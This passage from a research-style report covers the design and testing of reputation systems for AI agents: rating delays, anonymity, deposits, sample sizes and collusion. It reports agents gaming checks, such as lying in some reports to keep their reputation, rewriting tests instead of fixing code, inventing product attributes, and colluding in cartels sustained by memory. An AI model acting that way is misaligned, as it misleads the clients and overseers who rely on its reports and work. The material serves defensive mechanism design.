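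Weighting raters by past accuracy requires a record of each rater. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's report triggers a check if the agent's reputation is at least 2/3, the level at which newcomers start. One false report lowers a newcomer's reputation to 1/2. If true and false reports count equally, two true reports restore it to 2/3, so an agent can lie in a third of its reports indefinitely. With a larger fixed penalty, a liar's reputation still settles at a stable level, but a penalty that grows with every lie makes it decay. A growing penalty requires a long record of each rater's reports under a lasting identity, so it cannot work with credentials that nobody can link to a rater.

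The value of rater weights also depends on how many ratings there are. Johnson replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, a programme in which users of the platform X rate notes on posts. With 5 to 15 ratings per note, his reputation-weighted protocol matched the programme's decision 1.5 percentage points more often than a simple majority vote did. With more than 200 ratings, it matched 3.2 points less often. The raters were people, and the benchmark was the programme's own decision, which may be wrong.

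A good score can also reduce the complaints that are meant to check it. The model in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* assumes that misled buyers complain less often about merchants they trust. Its penalty therefore grows with reputation, and is 4.6 times as large per complaint for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Complaint rates below 7.5 per cent carry no penalty, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. Without this allowance, mistaken complaints would hurt honest merchants with good reputations most.

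| Settings | What goes wrong | A way out |
|---|---|---|
| Late publication and a short half-life | Ratings have lost much of their weight when they appear | A half-life of about seven times the delay |
| Fast forgetting and a hard pass mark | A rejected agent returns without new evidence | Hidden tests before it returns |
| Unlinkable raters and weights for each rater | Nobody knows which raters were wrong before | Names that only the operator knows |
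| Hidden names and exact, immediate scores | The agent works out who complained | Publication in batches |
| Batches and early feedback to the agent | After one good rating, the agent can cheat on the rest of the batch | Explanations only after publication |
| Trial jobs for newcomers and free identities | Cheats collect trial jobs under new names | A deposit, or a limit per owner |
| High scores and fewer complaints | Trusted agents get away with more | Random checks that ignore the score |

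### Agents of one company

Suppose a company runs 40 agents on several models, and a dispatcher program sends each agent ten jobs a day in its specialty. The agents keep no profits and cannot open new accounts. The company mainly needs to know what each agent is good at and when one gets worse. The last column of the table shows whether each setting is based on evidence or on argument.

| Choice | Setting | Reason | Basis |
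|---|---|---|---|
| What a rating covers | The outcome, separately for each kind of task | Skill at one task may not carry over to another | Argument |
| Who rates | Hidden tests, then judges from other model families | Most judges passed their own faulty code too often | Evidence: language models |
| Score | Beta score, calculated in code | It worked fairly well with both models tested | Evidence: language models |
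| Who sees it | All agents, with instructions for using it | Instructions helped one of two models use the same scores | Evidence: language models |
| Timing | At once, when all judges of a job have filed | Hidden votes made group decisions more precise | Evidence: simulation |
| Ageing | Half-life of two days, or 20 jobs | The score soon reflects a change in quality | Argument |
| Names | Visible inside the company | Engineers can trace a faulty judge | Argument |
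| Owner of the record | The model version and its instructions | The company can change either | Argument |
| Assigning work | In proportion to the score | A hard filter stopped new evidence from arriving | Evidence: simulation |

With this half-life, the aged average of an agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The dispatcher should therefore ignore small differences between agents.

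When an agent rewrites a test instead of fixing the program, a hidden test fails and the judges record the edit. The agent's score falls within minutes, the dispatcher sends it less work, and an engineer reads the judges' reasons. A repaired version of the agent starts with part of the old version's record.

The company does not need deposits, or sealed ratings, because the agents do not rate their judges. It should be careful about making agents compete for a high rank. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, language-model merchants under competitive pressure invented product attributes in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, even though they were told to be honest.

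### An open market of strangers

In an open market, an owner can profit from cheating and then disappear. Suppose a typical agent does five jobs a day, clients take up to three days to rate, and the registry publishes ratings in batches of five. A rating can appear four days after the job, because the batch can take another day to fill. For the rating to keep 90 per cent of its weight by then, its half-life has to be at least 26 days, so the registry sets it to 30.

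The same delay lets an agent have 20 unrated jobs at once. If its owner plans to abandon it, the agent can cheat all 20 clients before the first complaint appears, and no score can deter it. In the running example, the agent earns 2 extra each time it cheats. If clients report half of all cheating and reviewers uphold those complaints, the agent must lose at least 4 per upheld complaint. Twenty open jobs therefore need a deposit of 80, a little more than five days' honest profit. A newcomer could start with a deposit of 8 and two open jobs, which would limit it to about one job every two days. A job ten times the usual size needs a deposit ten times as large.

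| Choice | Setting | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rating covers | Jobs with a verified payment | Almost no ratings in the ERC-8004 registry came with proof of a job | Evidence: field data |
| Who rates | The client, plus reviewers for one random job in ten | Clients may miss cheating or lie | Argument |
| Score | Beta score weighted by job value, with a cap for each group of linked raters | One group filed three quarters of the ratings on BSC | Evidence: field data |
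| Who sees it | Everyone sees the score and formula, and only reviewers see full reasons | The details can identify a client | Argument |
| Timing | The agent rates on delivery, and the client's rating appears in a batch | Sellers on eBay retaliated against complaints | Evidence: people |
| Ageing | Half-life of 30 days | It has to be long compared with the delay | Argument |
| Names | Only the operator knows them | Employers were more critical in private ratings | Evidence: people |
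| Owner of the record | The owner, the account and the model version | A new account should not erase a bad record | Argument |
| Entry | A deposit for every open job | Ratings cannot deter an agent that is about to retire | Argument |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that registries that cannot yet require proof of payment start with a milder measure, counting ratings with evidence separately from those without. Clients could then ignore the ratings without evidence.

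This design still works poorly for agents that get few jobs. An agent with one job a week needs about a month to fill a batch, and by then its first rating has lost half its weight. The registry could publish smaller batches for such agents, but their clients would be easier to identify. It could also lengthen the half-life, but then a bad agent's old good ratings would count for longer. The right compromise depends on how often agents with few jobs cheat, which the registry would have to measure.

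### A test that separates the choices

Changing several settings at once makes the result hard to interpret. In July 2014 Airbnb began to reveal both sides' reviews together and, as *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes, also shortened the deadline for writing them from 30 days to 14. A simple comparison of the site before and after would mix the two effects.

A tester can start with a market without reputation, add a complete reference design, and then change the design's choices, first one at a time and then two at a time. With eight choices and two settings for each, this takes 38 versions (one baseline, one reference design, eight single changes and 28 pairs). Testing every combination would take 256. If 38 is too many, the tester can start with the pairs in the table of conflicts.

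A test that compares reputation mechanisms should use the same agents, tasks and starting conditions for each one. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and games fixed while changing the cooperation mechanism. Bolton and colleagues used the same eight random sequences of roles, partners and product values for each of their rating systems. They also compared averages for whole groups of traders, because traders in a group influence one another. For the same reason, a test with AI agents should count each simulated market as one observation, however many jobs it contains. A fixed random seed can reproduce the tasks and the matching of agents with clients, but a language model's answers may still vary between runs.

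Designers should test every version with an honest population and with a strategic one. The strategic population should include scripted agents that exploit a good reputation, return under new names, praise their own copies, or cheat just after an update. It should also include language models that know the rules and are told to maximise income, because they may find tricks that the designer did not script.

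*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* compares a condition in which lying lowered a merchant's reputation and sales with one in which the merchant's reputation stayed high whatever it did. The merchants lied much less when lying reduced their sales. The mechanism also sent a merchant a short note asking it to reconsider its behaviour whenever its score fell, so the researchers tested a placebo note sent at matching times. The placebo did not explain the restraint. Tests of any mechanism that gives agents advice need a similar control, because otherwise researchers may credit the ratings with the effect of the advice.

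The tester also has to check that each part of the mechanism was active. Johnson switched off parts of his protocol one at a time, with 30 seeds for each version. Letting agents see one another's votes reduced precision by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, the largest effect of any part. Switching off sanctions changed nothing, because no agent had triggered one. The paper nevertheless reports that 3.3 to 6.8 per cent of honest or broken agents received serious sanctions, so this figure must count something else. Clear definitions like these would help to prevent such confusion:

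| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Share of jobs that pass tests the mechanism never uses |
| Score accuracy | Average gap between an agent's score and its true success rate |
| Cheating around publication | Cheating rate in the five jobs before an update, compared with the five after it |
| Newcomer survival | Share of honest newcomers that still get work after 30 days |
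| False accusations | Share of honest agents that fall below the pass mark |
| Gains from manipulation | A strategic agent's income, minus its income with the same seed if it is honest |
| Harm to outsiders | Losses of parties that cannot file ratings |

### How many runs a test of delay and anonymity needs

Suppose a test compares publishing ratings immediately with publishing them after four days, and showing raters' names to the agent with hiding them, which gives four combinations. It measures the share of jobs on which strategic agents cheat in one simulated market. If the delay raises that share by 5 percentage points when names are shown and 3 when they are hidden, the main effect of delay is the average, 4 points, and the interaction between delay and naming is the difference, 2 points.

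*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of an estimated interaction as the sum of each combination's variance divided by its number of runs. With n runs per combination and a standard deviation of σ between runs, this is 4σ²/n. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of size I at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test needs

$$n=\frac{4\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{I^2}\approx\frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{I^2}.$$

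If σ is 5 percentage points, n is 197, or 788 runs in total. Detecting the main effect of delay takes only 13 runs per combination. Before rounding, the interaction needs 16 times as many runs as the main effect, the same ratio as in the title of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, and here it is also half as large. Each difference multiplies the necessary number of runs by four.

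These effect sizes and the value of σ are assumptions. In Johnson's simulations, the precision of the group's decisions had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.4 points between runs. If σ is 2 points, 32 runs per combination would be enough. But Johnson's agents were simple programs, and language-model agents may vary more, so a tester should first estimate σ from a pilot.

Using the same seeds in all four combinations can also save runs. If results with the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 99 seeds and 396 runs. Testing three effects at once (delay, anonymity and their interaction) requires more runs, because correcting for the higher risk of a false positive takes a larger sample. In a planning example with yes-or-no outcomes, *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) found that this correction raised the required sample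 from 720 to 1,056.

A large interaction can be detected with a smaller sample than a small one. Data Colada calculates that if a second factor removes 70 per cent of an effect, each group has to be four times as large as in a test of the first factor alone. A small test that finds no interaction is weak evidence that there is none. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials, describes a theoretical case in which the interaction is not significant although a treatment's effect when given alone differs considerably from its average effect. A registry that sets delay and anonymity separately because a test found no significant interaction could misjudge their effects in the same way.

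### When reputation supports collusion

Reputation can also help agents cooperate at others' expense. Suppose several repair agents agree to keep prices high and pass work only to members in good standing. A member earns 3 per job if it keeps the agreement and 5 if it undercuts the others once, after which they exclude it. These payoffs match the running example, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.4. Clients pay too much, but they may still give good ratings because the repairs work.

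Several settings that deter cheating would also help such a cartel. Publishing ratings quickly exposes a member that breaks the agreement, and a long rating history prolongs its exclusion. Named ratings let members check that the others have punished it. If only paying clients can rate, members have fewer ways to punish one another, though they still can when they hire each other for parts of a job.

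No one seems to have directly tested yet whether a public reputation mechanism sustains collusion among language-model agents. The closest evidence concerns private memory. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies agents that check each other's work under a verification rule they cannot satisfy. The agents kept colluding after the incentive that had led them to collude was gone. Their memory of the interaction sustained the collusion, and part of that memory was often enough. By contrast, in work the paper cites, collusion between pricing programs trained by trial and error was fragile because each program had adapted to one particular rival.

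Collusion might last longer with a public record than with private memory, because an agent that replaces a colluding one can read the record. This is an argument by analogy, and the record may not contain enough information to restart the agreement. To test it, a tester could let a cartel form, then remove its incentive, replace some members and delete the public record, in separate runs and in combination. If outsiders' losses fell only when the record was deleted, the reputation mechanism would be helping to sustain the collusion. Tewolde lists collusion that harms third parties among the questions his group is still studying.

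### Mechanism cards

AI companies publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Tewolde proposes a similar mechanism card for the rules under which agents cooperate. It would state what infrastructure the mechanism requires, its formal model and guarantees, the version tested, its measured performance and any safety failures. A card for the open market could look like this:

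| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Verified payments, deposits, independent reviewers, and an operator that runs no agents of its own |
| Guarantee | Cheating on a standard job does not pay if reviewers uphold complaints about at least half of all cheating and each one costs the agent at least 4 |
| Version | The score formula, batches of five, a 30-day half-life, and the rules for linking raters |
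| Tests | The models, populations and number of runs, with every measure and its margin of error |
| Gaps | Pairs of settings that nobody has tested together |
| Failures | Long waits for slow agents, successful manipulation, and any harm to outsiders |

The guarantee depends on a reporting rate that may change, so the operator should keep estimating that rate from random checks and publish the latest estimate on the card. Test results for one set of models may not hold for their successors. A registry that replaces its judges or admits agents built on a new model would need to repeat at least the tests with strategic agents and date the new results.
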